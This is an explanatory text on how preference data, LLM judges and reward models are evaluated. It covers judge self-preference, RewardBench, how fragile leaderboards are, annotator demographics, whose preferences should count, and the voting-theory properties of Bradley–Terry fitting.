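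A judge that often chooses its own responses isn't necessarily biased, since a strong system's responses often are better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) argue in *Play Favorites* that earlier studies often confused real differences in quality with bias. They also criticise the assumption that LLM judges and people distribute their scores in the same way. If a judge gives every response 8 out of 10 where people give 6, it seems to favour its own responses, even though it scores other systems' responses just as generously. The paper proposes a statistical method for separating a judge's bias from these differences in quality and scoring.

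Finding the bias requires a separate measure of response quality. Arena uses people's votes, which accounts for strong systems deserving to win often but treats voters as right, even though their votes track factual accuracy only weakly. Some of the extra 70% could come from judges detecting errors that voters missed. It could equally come from judges repeating their own errors, because a system that has learned something false will tend to write it as a contestant and accept it as a judge.

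*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "gold" judgements as a stand-in for true quality, so the difficulty becomes choosing the gold judgements. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using tasks whose answers can be checked. A judge's preference for its own response is justified if that response is correct and the other is wrong, and harmful if its own is wrong and the other is correct. Much of the strong models' preference for their own responses was justified, but harmful cases remained.

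This is good evidence against treating all self-preference as bias. It applies less well to tasks without an answer key, such as career advice or poetry, which are the tasks for which developers most need human preferences. Researchers studying those tasks have little choice but to compare the judge's preferences with people's, as Arena did. A developer who only wants a fair ranking can avoid part of the problem by using a judge that isn't one of the models being ranked. Arena's preference model writes no responses for the leaderboard, so it can't favour its own.

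### Test sets for reward models

A developer choosing a reward model for training wants to know how good the resulting policy will be. Measuring this directly, by training a policy with every candidate and asking people to compare the results, is slow and expensive, so developers use test sets in which the better response to each prompt is already known.

RewardBench (2024) has 2,985 prompts covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Each comes with a better and a worse response, and a reward model's score depends on how often it rates the better one higher. Frick and colleagues tested whether such scores predict results after training. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench each scored all the responses. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top-scoring response to each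 prompt with a randomly drawn one. They then trained a copy of the small model on those pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely without a separate stage of reinforcement learning. Visitors to Chatbot Arena (now Arena) cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained copies and a few untrained models.

| Model that visitors voted on | Arena rating |
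|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B trained with Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before this training | 1178 |
| Trained with InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Training with four of the nine reward models slightly lowered the small model's rating, though the differences were within the margin of error. The largest reward model ranked last, and InternLM2's smaller version did better than its larger one. Higher RewardBench scores correlated with lower ratings after training. This result is from 2024 and covers nine reward models chosen from among the high scorers, where small differences in score may mean little.

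Frick and colleagues also looked for measures that predicted the ratings better, and accuracy on single human votes was the best. Rank correlation, on which AutoEval does so well, had almost no relation to the ratings.

Ranking systems involves averaging the score over thousands of prompts, so unrelated mistakes cancel. In training, the reward model compares responses that the same policy wrote to the same prompt, and each mistake reinforces the wrong response to that prompt. Knowing which system is better on average doesn't help with that comparison. Arena's 0.98 is therefore evidence that its preference model can rank systems, but very little evidence that the model would be a good training target.

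The researchers' measures reached a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings after training. When they judged each reward model mainly by the kinds of prompt on which it did worst, the correlation for accuracy rose to 0.80, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one area. But with only nine reward models, sampling error alone means the true correlation could be between about 0.2 and 0.95. They also compared 12 measures across 12 domains, and the best of that many results will look stronger than it is. The experiment covered one small model and one training method.

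RewardBench 2, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, is a harder test with new prompts from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to find the one good response among four, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. The test covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on the subject. Another part uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. Its developers found that scores on the test predicted results well in best-of-N sampling but less reliably in reinforcement learning, where the result also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same base model.

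Newer test sets also cover images. Arena says its image reward model scored more than 9 points higher on MMRB2, which Meta released in 2026, than the next-best model that scores images one at a time. In October 2026 Arena reported training image generators on a reward that combined 5 million human votes with written criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live leaderboard. This shows that votes can be a useful training target, at least when combined with written criteria. But Arena's result doesn't establish whether a reward model with a higher test score would have produced a better generator, and the people who judged the generator came from the same public whose votes were used to train it.

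For now, a poor score on a test set is a reason to reject a reward model, and a good score is a reason to try training the intended policy with it.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Rankings from human votes have weaknesses too, because a few votes can determine which model comes first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top position. Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to make two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place.

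Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two systems, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model. The refit confirmed the swaps they report, but the method may miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would also swap the two systems.

The two votes had so much influence because each recorded a leading system's loss to a far weaker one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Unexpected results move Bradley–Terry scores the most, so a loss that had a 10% chance lowers a system's score nine times as much as a win that had a 90% chance raises it. Nobody knows why those two people voted as they did, but Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher on the study, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that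 they may have misclicked or not paid attention.

Even so, two upsets can't move a rating far. If a system with 5,000 votes beats its typical opponent 72% of the time, removing two losses that each had a 10% chance of happening raises its rating by about 0.3 points, with the other systems' ratings held fixed. Removing two votes can therefore change the leader only if the top two systems are about that close. With a gap of 0.3 points, people would choose the higher-rated system in 50.04% of comparisons, so a user who picked the other one would lose practically nothing.

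The votes were also the ones whose removal would most affect the ranking. When Huang and colleagues instead removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 of them, the same system stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. On every other leaderboard they tested, the top system stayed the same in every trial. The problem also affects rankings outside AI and rankings that don't use human votes. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a set of NBA results, and removing nine of 49,938 verdicts by an LLM judge changed the top system on another version of Chatbot Arena.

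Confidence intervals help, but they don't remove the ranking's sensitivity to a few votes. Arena also publishes rankings in which systems with overlapping intervals can share a place, but removing 29 of the 57,477 votes still changed which systems shared first place. Any cut-off has this problem, because some system will fall just on one side of it.

MT-bench was the most stable of the AI leaderboards. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues attribute this stability to its expert annotators and 80 carefully written questions. MT-bench also compared only six systems, so the top two may simply have been further apart. For public leaderboards, Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, which fits the finding that people repeat strong preferences more reliably than slight ones.

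This fragility matters most to those who treat first place as a prize, and companies do advertise it. When the top systems are nearly equal, a few careless votes can decide which one comes first, and so can privately testing several variants before release. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard (2026) had 9.2 million votes on 427 systems. The leader was 7 points ahead, which corresponds to a 51% win rate against the runner-up, and the systems from third to tenth place were within 11 points of one another.

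Arena's score for a new model can be imprecise even when the total number of votes is large. According to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the mid-October table, the leader, Gemini 4 Argon, had 4,892 votes and a margin of error of 9 points either way, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 79,415 votes and a margin of 3. Argon's 18-point lead was larger than those margins. In the November table, adjacent models in the top ten were at most 8 points apart, and Arena claims better than 90% accuracy for AutoEval only when the gap exceeds 10.

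## Whose preferences are collected and whose should count

Nine million votes can distinguish two AI systems whose scores differ by a few points, but they all come from people who chose to visit Arena's site, and other people might have voted differently. A developer can survey its annotators to learn who supplies its labels, but it can't use that survey to decide whose preferences should count, which is a moral question.

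### The people who supply the labels

Developers get labels from paid contractors, from volunteers who vote on public sites, and from samples that researchers recruit to resemble a population.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the roughly 40 contractors behind InstructGPT as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI also looked for applicants who judged responses as its researchers did, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that agreeing with them less than 75% of the time counted against an applicant. For the assistant it described in 2022, Anthropic chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, without screening for agreement with its researchers, and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Such screening probably makes annotators agree more with one another, so the 73% agreement among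 InstructGPT's contractors is a poor guide to how often members of the public would agree with one another.

Volunteers choose whether to take part and which prompts to submit. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe Chatbot Arena's users as a narrow community that mostly brings coding and other practical tasks. They also list Chatbot Arena among the datasets that do not collect contributors' demographics, so researchers cannot compare its voters with the public. The site has grown a great deal since they wrote this description.

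Researchers know most about the samples they recruit themselves, because they set the quotas and ask the questions. Even these samples usually include only people who take part in paid online studies and can read English.

### How PRISM's results depended on the participants

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to record who made each judgement. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first filled in a survey about their background and wrote a short description of how an AI model should behave. They then held six conversations: two on any topic they liked, two on something related to their values, and two on a subject that divides people where they live. Up to four of 21 AI models responded to each opening message, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".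 The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

In the UK and the US, the researchers recruited samples of 300 that roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies with quotas, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. The whole sample still overrepresented white, Western and educated people. PRISM remains in use because few datasets link judgements to detailed profiles. For example, *PRISM-X* (2026) uses it to study personalised fine-tuning.

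The models' ranking changed with the group that rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this movement is probably chance, because the researchers picked out each model's largest moves from many groups. They also found that random samples of 100 participants barely separated the ten best models. The roughly 900 participants outside the UK and US samples came from several regions, so each regional ranking is probably based on a few hundred people at most.

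Groups may also rank models differently because they discuss different topics with them. But differences between individuals persisted when the prompt was the same, for example when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues also compared PRISM with Chatbot Arena's votes. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, while the small open model Zephyr 7B did significantly better. The comparison can't isolate the effect of who voted, because PRISM's prompts were more controversial and its models were instructed to keep responses to 50 words.

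In another experiment, the researchers drew different groups of participants, found the model each group rated highest on average, and calculated how well everyone would fare if they all had to use that model. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model that suited the population badly. In the US sample, all-male groups made worse choices for the population than representative groups did.

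Groups of 100 white participants seemed to make slightly better choices for the US population as a whole than representative groups of 100, but non-white participants fared worse under the white groups' choices. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have considered the all-white panel an improvement.

No model suited everyone. In the US sample, participants chose the most successful model first 45% of the time when it appeared with three randomly chosen rivals. Random picking would give each model 25%, so this is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds. If choices follow the four-option version of the Bradley–Terry model and the three rivals are equally good, a 45% share means the winner would beat each of them in 71% of head-to-head comparisons.

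### Many people judging the same responses

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so few of them judged the same response. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset from OpenAI, has fewer people and countries but many more people judging each response. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts, and each prompt had about 17 participants on average. Participants also rated criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset held 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

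The criteria can reveal disagreements that a ranking hides. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while another calls for Islamic context to explain the practice. The dataset's shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

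They then turned the criteria into scores and tested them on new responses to 140 of the prompts. The judges were 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. The higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of individual comparisons in both groups. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching about 75% of its pairwise orderings.

This is limited evidence that criteria from one group can carry over to another. OpenAI recruited both groups, and an average over 297 people from 31 countries can hide a country where the scores fail.

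### Whose opinions reward models match

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whether seven open reward models favoured some groups' opinions over others'. The main test used 493 questions with ordered answers from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. Yang gave each reward model a question together with one of its possible answers, recorded the score r, and repeated this for every answer. The scores then became a set of percentages:

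$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{\exp(r(q,c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(r(q,c'))}$$

Here q is the question, c is one answer, and the sum runs over all the answers. Yang compared these percentages with the share of each demographic group that gave each answer. The match on one question is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where N is the number of answers and W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the answer scale that responses would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A match of 1 is perfect. Yang averaged it over all the questions and repeated the exercise on PRISM with a different measure of distance.

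How well a reward model matched people depended mostly on which model it was. The match with PRISM's respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for the larger of two Pythia models. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with more extreme political views and some religious groups had some of the poorest matches.

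A reward model can match a group well without sharing its opinions. Suppose the model's scores for a question's two answers are close, and convert to 55% for "yes" and 45% for "no". Its match is 0.65 with a group that splits 90 to 10 for "yes", but 0.85 with a group that splits 40 to 60, even though most of the second group says "no". Reward models with small score gaps will therefore appear to match any group whose answers are evenly spread, which could explain part of the ranking.

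The audit also can't show where the models' leanings came from. For example, Starling's developers trained it on AI-generated feedback, so their choice of human annotators can't directly explain its results.

Yang then tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups. One method added a short self-description to the prompt, such as a statement that the person was born female. Another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third added a survey question about the trait along with the answer. The effects on the match were 0.09, 0.15 and 0.06, where 0.1 conventionally counts as small. Yang describes "almost no statistically significant effects" but also reports that all three differences were highly significant. With thousands of comparisons, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the effect sizes are more informative. Most of the models matched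 the target groups better without steering.

A developer who wants a group's preferences in a reward model therefore shouldn't assume that naming the group in the prompt will supply them. But Yang ran these models in 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Better data about annotators still leaves a developer to decide why their judgements should matter. Coyne distinguishes three possible reasons.

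On the *extension* view, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every response. A designer who disagrees with an annotator can overrule them. InstructGPT's researchers took this view when they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

On the *evidence* view, annotators know something that the designers may not. It may be an independent fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or a community's standards, such as what its members find offensive. Ignoring annotators would be a mistake for the same reason that ignoring any other evidence would be.

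On the *authority* view, annotators have standing to decide, so the developer has a reason to follow their decision even if it thinks the decision is wrong. Coyne doubts that any single annotator has this standing. A randomly chosen group that represents the population might have it, like a small legislature, if the developer has agreed to accept the group's decisions.

Take a user who asks for a joke about an ethnic minority. The developer wants to know whether the response is harmful, and the purpose of asking affects nearly every step:

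| Purpose | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People whose judgements tend to match the designers' | Does this joke break company policy? | Correct it using the designers' own answers |
| Find out whether the joke does harm | People with relevant knowledge, including members of the minority | Given what you know, is this joke likely to harm people? | Find out who is better informed, then settle on an answer |
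| Measure community standards | A representative sample of the community | Would most people here find this joke harmful? | Record the percentages |
| Give the public authority | A random, representative group | Should the assistant be able to tell this joke? | Use a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

Suppose 100 randomly chosen people judge the joke, and 12 of them belong to the minority. Ten of those 12 call it harmful, as do 18 of the other 88, for a total of 28. If company policy forbids such jokes and the annotators' job is to apply it, the 72 who did not call the joke harmful made a mistake. A developer investigating the harm itself would ask why members of the minority answered so differently, and might conclude that they know something the others don't. A developer measuring community standards needs only the overall figure of 28%. If the 100 people have the authority to decide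 and do so by majority, the assistant may tell the joke.

Agreement among annotators is a reasonable check on their work when they are applying a policy or reporting a fact, but a bad one when the aim is to represent a divided public, because annotators who answer accurately will then disagree.

Coyne recommends splitting a broad quality such as harmlessness into separate questions and collecting labels for each one differently. Designers may decide the assistant's tone, relevant experts can check a medical dose, and a sample of the community can report what it finds offensive. Coyne reserves authority for matters such as whether an assistant should take a stance on a political controversy. These labels all affect one system, so someone must still decide what happens when they conflict.

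Developers often don't make clear why they are collecting annotators' judgments. InstructGPT's contractors had to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have read this as asking them to apply OpenAI's policy, their own values or the community's standards. Coyne is more worried about developers who present annotators as independent experts or representatives of the public while still controlling their answers. The annotators then seem responsible for a harmful response, although the developer made the important decisions.

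The authority view is the hardest to put into practice. The public hasn't consented to the annotators' decisions, and annotators who work alone don't hear one another's arguments as legislators do. The view is more convincing as a standard for a carefully run public panel than as a description of ordinary annotation.

### Equal weight, expertise and stakes

A developer who accepts that outsiders have a claim must also decide whether some of them should count for more.

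With equal weights, nobody has to prove that their views deserve a hearing. Equal weighting is also easy to defend to people who lose a vote, because they had the same say as everyone else and may win the next one. But it ignores how much each person has at stake, so a small minority may lose every vote on questions that mainly concern its members. In the joke example, 70 people outside the minority outvote the ten members who think the joke is harmful, even if most of the 70 hardly care.

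The case for giving experts more weight is clearest when a question has a right answer. If each of 101 annotators independently has a 60% chance of answering a question about a medicine correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority's accuracy falls to about 2%, and a single competent pharmacist would be a better guide.

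Factual expertise doesn't settle disagreements about values. A pharmacist knows which dose is dangerous but has no special authority on how blunt an assistant should be with a frightened patient. Someone also has to decide who counts as an expert. If the developer picks experts who share its outlook, it is still relying on its own judgement while appearing to defer to others.

Members of a minority may have a kind of expertise about jokes at their expense, since they may foresee harms that other people miss. They may also have a claim to have their preferences counted because they will suffer the consequences. Only the claim from expertise depends on their being right more often than other people.

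The all-affected principle in political theory holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. One extension gives more weight to those with more at stake, which would protect the ten people in the joke example from 70 others who barely care. Yet a large stake doesn't always create a legitimate claim. If a user asks whether a restaurant failed its last hygiene inspection, the owner may have more to lose from a truthful answer than any single diner has to gain, but that doesn't justify letting the owner suppress it. Before weighting preferences by stake, the developer must judge which interests are legitimate and how badly each response would damage them. Those are often the questions it hoped to answer by collecting stakeholders' preferences.

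None of the principles works well for every question. Expertise should carry the most weight on questions of fact, and equal weight is a sensible starting point where reasonable people disagree about values. The case for unequal weights is strongest when a response seriously harms an identifiable group but does not harm most voters.

### People who never see the response

Comparisons between responses record the choices of people who read those responses. A response can also affect people who don't read it, and it may even satisfy the user at their expense.

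One CoVal prompt comes from a hypothetical manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and wants a legal way to avoid hiring them. The manager would see the response and could vote on it, but the women who apply for the job would probably never know it existed. CoVal's participants wanted the response to warn the manager about legal penalties and challenge the stereotype. On average, they opposed helping the manager even within the law.

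Annotators can protect people outside the conversation when the harm is obvious from the text. They are less likely to notice harm that comes from many responses together. For example, a persuasive political message may seem acceptable by itself, but a campaign could send millions of versions, each adapted to its recipient.

A developer can recruit people from the groups likely to be affected, or tell annotators to consider outsiders when they choose. Neither method works well if nobody can predict who the outsiders will be. For serious harms, the developer can also set a rule that user preferences cannot override, but then it must decide whose judgement the rule should follow.

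### What OpenAI's public consultation changed

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports the results of a survey about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The survey covered about 1,000 people, whose answers later went into CoVal. About a third lived in the US, and all could read English. They ranked responses to prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and explained their choices, but did not read the Model Spec itself.

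OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% doesn't directly measure public support for the Model Spec, because the reasoning model had to interpret vague rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretations.

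Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. One change it adopted mostly clarified an existing rule on political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the results, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or demographic group for manipulation. The new text allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience under the same condition, and explicitly covers any subject, including a particular politician or party.

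OpenAI turned down two more consequential proposals at that stage. Many participants wanted the models to produce more political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI considered too risky because it could enable large-scale targeting. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already intended to allow it but said that doing so responsibly required more work. In October 2025 the company announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision by saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2025). Since the plan came before the survey, the announcement isn't good evidence that the participants changed OpenAI's mind.

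In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence while OpenAI kept the authority to decide. OpenAI's reviewers weighed the participants' preferences against safety policy and existing product plans, and the company didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranking rules, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others. Coyne describes an alternative called Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside group chooses the principles and an AI system applies them.

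OpenAI had reason to keep the final decision because participants judged each response in isolation. They could support erotica, for example, without considering children's safety or users' emotional dependence. If the company had promised to follow their rankings, it would have had to act on judgements that overlooked some of the people most at risk.

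## What one score does when people disagree

OpenAI's reviewers could decide how to handle each disagreement. Fitting one preference model to pooled comparisons from thousands of people resolves every disagreement without the developer making those decisions. Under idealised conditions, the model ranks outputs by the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century.

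### Fitting a model is already a vote

The *Borda score* of a response is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of people who prefer response y to response z, and D for the distribution from which the developer draws responses to compare. Then

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

The theorem is that fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank the responses to a prompt in exactly the same order as their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace its central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The theorem holds if the developer has unlimited comparisons, draws both responses in each pair independently from D, and lets the model give each response any score,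 regardless of the others' scores. A best fit with finite scores must also exist.

The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in any one score leaves the expected loss L unchanged, so for every response y

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big] = 0$$

where σ is the logistic function. Rearranging gives

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

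Define f(t) as the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all z. This function is the same for every response, and it always rises with t. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), the Borda scores and the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order.

The middle step also shows that the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over all opponents, equals the true one. Its predictions for particular pairs can still be wrong.

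### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the result with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green.

| Colour | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Total wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1.55 |
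| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 | 1.24 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 | 0 |

Red gets the highest score, although three of the five people put blue first. The fitted model predicts that people choose red over blue 58% of the time, but 60% choose blue. Training magnifies this error. With a penalty weight of 0.1 for moving away from the starting policy, as in the earlier example, a policy that initially produces red and blue equally often ends up producing red about 21 times as often as blue.

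Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a plain failure, because a majority wants blue. Blue is also the *Condorcet winner*, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes the pooled preferences, a Condorcet winner exists and gets the top score. So red can overtake blue only because the model does not correctly describe these five people's pooled preferences.

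There is still an argument for red, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over intense or narrow-majority support, which makes it good at finding compromises. The usual complaint is that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Which colour is better for the group depends on how strongly people feel, and the rankings don't record that. If the three blue supporters would be nearly as happy with red, and the other two can't stand blue, red is better. If the three find red almost worthless and the other two barely care, blue is better.

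The result is harder to defend if we remove green. With only red and blue to choose from, blue wins by three votes to two and gets the higher score. Adding green gives red the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

People can exploit this. If the three blue supporters claim to prefer green to red, the totals become six for blue, five for green and four for red. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who want to influence a preference model therefore have a reason to misreport what they think.

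### Taking the majority label first

Developers often collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule, though it looks like data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues explain that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to majority labels ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is the *Copeland rule*. Blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue now comes first.

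The Copeland rule ignores the size of each majority, so a win by three votes to two counts the same as a win by five to nil. Suppose 51% of people prefer X to each of its rivals, including Y, while 99% prefer Y to every response except X. The Copeland rule ranks X first. The Borda count ranks Y first as long as there are other rivals, and the Copeland result doesn't seem like an improvement. A developer who regards minority votes as mistakes has a reason to use majority labels, but if the developer regards those votes as real preferences, using majority labels throws away information about how many people disagree.

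### Majorities that go in a circle

Neither rule gives a good answer when majorities contradict one another. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red.

As with the circular preferences described earlier, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three colours the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, trace the failure to the gaps between scores. To match a two-thirds majority, the preferred colour must score log 2, or about 0.69, higher than the other. The three gaps round the circle would then add up to 2.08, but they must always add up to zero. Using majority labels doesn't help, because each colour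 wins one contest and loses one.

In practice, chance variation in training will give one colour a slightly higher score, and reinforcement learning may then make the model choose that colour far more often than the others. Some alternatives to a single score, such as Nash learning and maximal lotteries, would produce a mixture of the three.

If three people rank three responses at random, their majority preferences form a circle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6%. In a circle, most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Circles are rarer among real people because they share some tastes, but a preference model compares far more than three responses, so circles have more chances to appear.

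### Near-duplicate responses

A response's Borda score depends on which alternatives it is compared with, including how many copies of each answer there are. Suppose 100 people compare three responses to the question about regaining enthusiasm for a career. A is a short list of ideas, B is a detailed list, and C recommends a career coach. Sixty people prefer B to A, 65 prefer B to C, and 80 prefer A to C. The developer then adds a paraphrase of C, which people judge the same way as C.

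| Responses compared | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | (40 + 80) / 2 = 60% | (60 + 65) / 2 = 62.5% |
| A, B, C and the paraphrase of C | (40 + 80 + 80) / 3 = 66.7% | (60 + 65 + 65) / 3 = 63.3% |

The paraphrase moves A ahead of B, although it contains no new advice and most people still prefer B to A. This happens because the paraphrase gives extra weight to the comparison with C, which A wins by a larger margin than B does.

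This matters for language models because they often produce the same answer in many slightly different forms. The developer's methods for sampling and filtering responses determine how many versions of C end up in the dataset, and those methods have little to do with what people want.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard fitting has this weakness and propose a correction. They weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so responses in a crowded area count for less. If C and its paraphrase each get half of C's original weight, the averages return to 60% and 62.5%, and B is ahead again.

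The correction needs a measure of how similar two responses are, and any guarantee depends on how good the developer's chosen measure is. A measure based on wording would score "Take this with alcohol" and "Don't take this with alcohol" as near-duplicates, because they differ by only one word.

### When responses share parameters

The Borda theorem assumes that the model can score each response independently. Real preference models can't do this, because they use one set of parameters for all responses. Sharing parameters lets them score responses nobody has judged, but fitting one comparison can make them fit another less well.

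Suppose a model scores responses by length alone. Everyone ranks a 300-word response first, a 100-word response second and a 110-word response third. If the model rewards length, it gets two of the three comparisons right, both by wide margins, but it scores the 110-word response above the 100-word one even though everyone prefers the 100-word one.

Using a better measure than length doesn't remove the problem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that when a model scores responses by adding up weighted features, standard fitting can reverse a unanimous preference. It can also reverse majority preferences that such a model could have matched. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the unanimity result to more complex models. These theorems show that such reversals are possible, but not how often they occur in large preference models. Unanimous preferences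 are also rare in practice, so the unanimity result is best read as a sign that the Borda count's guarantees may not hold after ordinary training.

Dong and colleagues examine how finely the model should distinguish between responses. A coarse model treats different responses as the same, so it misses real preferences between them. A finer model can tell them apart, but it also picks up circular preferences that the coarse model couldn't detect. In tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the loss from missing detail fell as the models became finer, while the loss from circular preferences rose. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

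A finer model can always match a coarser one's scores by ignoring the extra detail, so its best possible fit can't be worse. Where the researchers found that total loss rose, the increase must come from how they grouped the responses or fitted the scores. Their work is stronger evidence that extra detail can't remove contradictions among people's preferences than that developers should prefer coarse models.

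### Predicting a spread of scores

A single score settles disagreement between annotators but also hides it. A response that every annotator finds mediocre can get the same score as one that half of them love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but the model doesn't see, such as who the annotator is or what instructions they followed. Their method, *distributional preference learning*, predicts a range of scores for each response.

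In one version, the model gives each response a mean score μ and a standard deviation s. The predicted chance of choosing A over B is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people choose A. If both are 2, it predicts 64%. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores.

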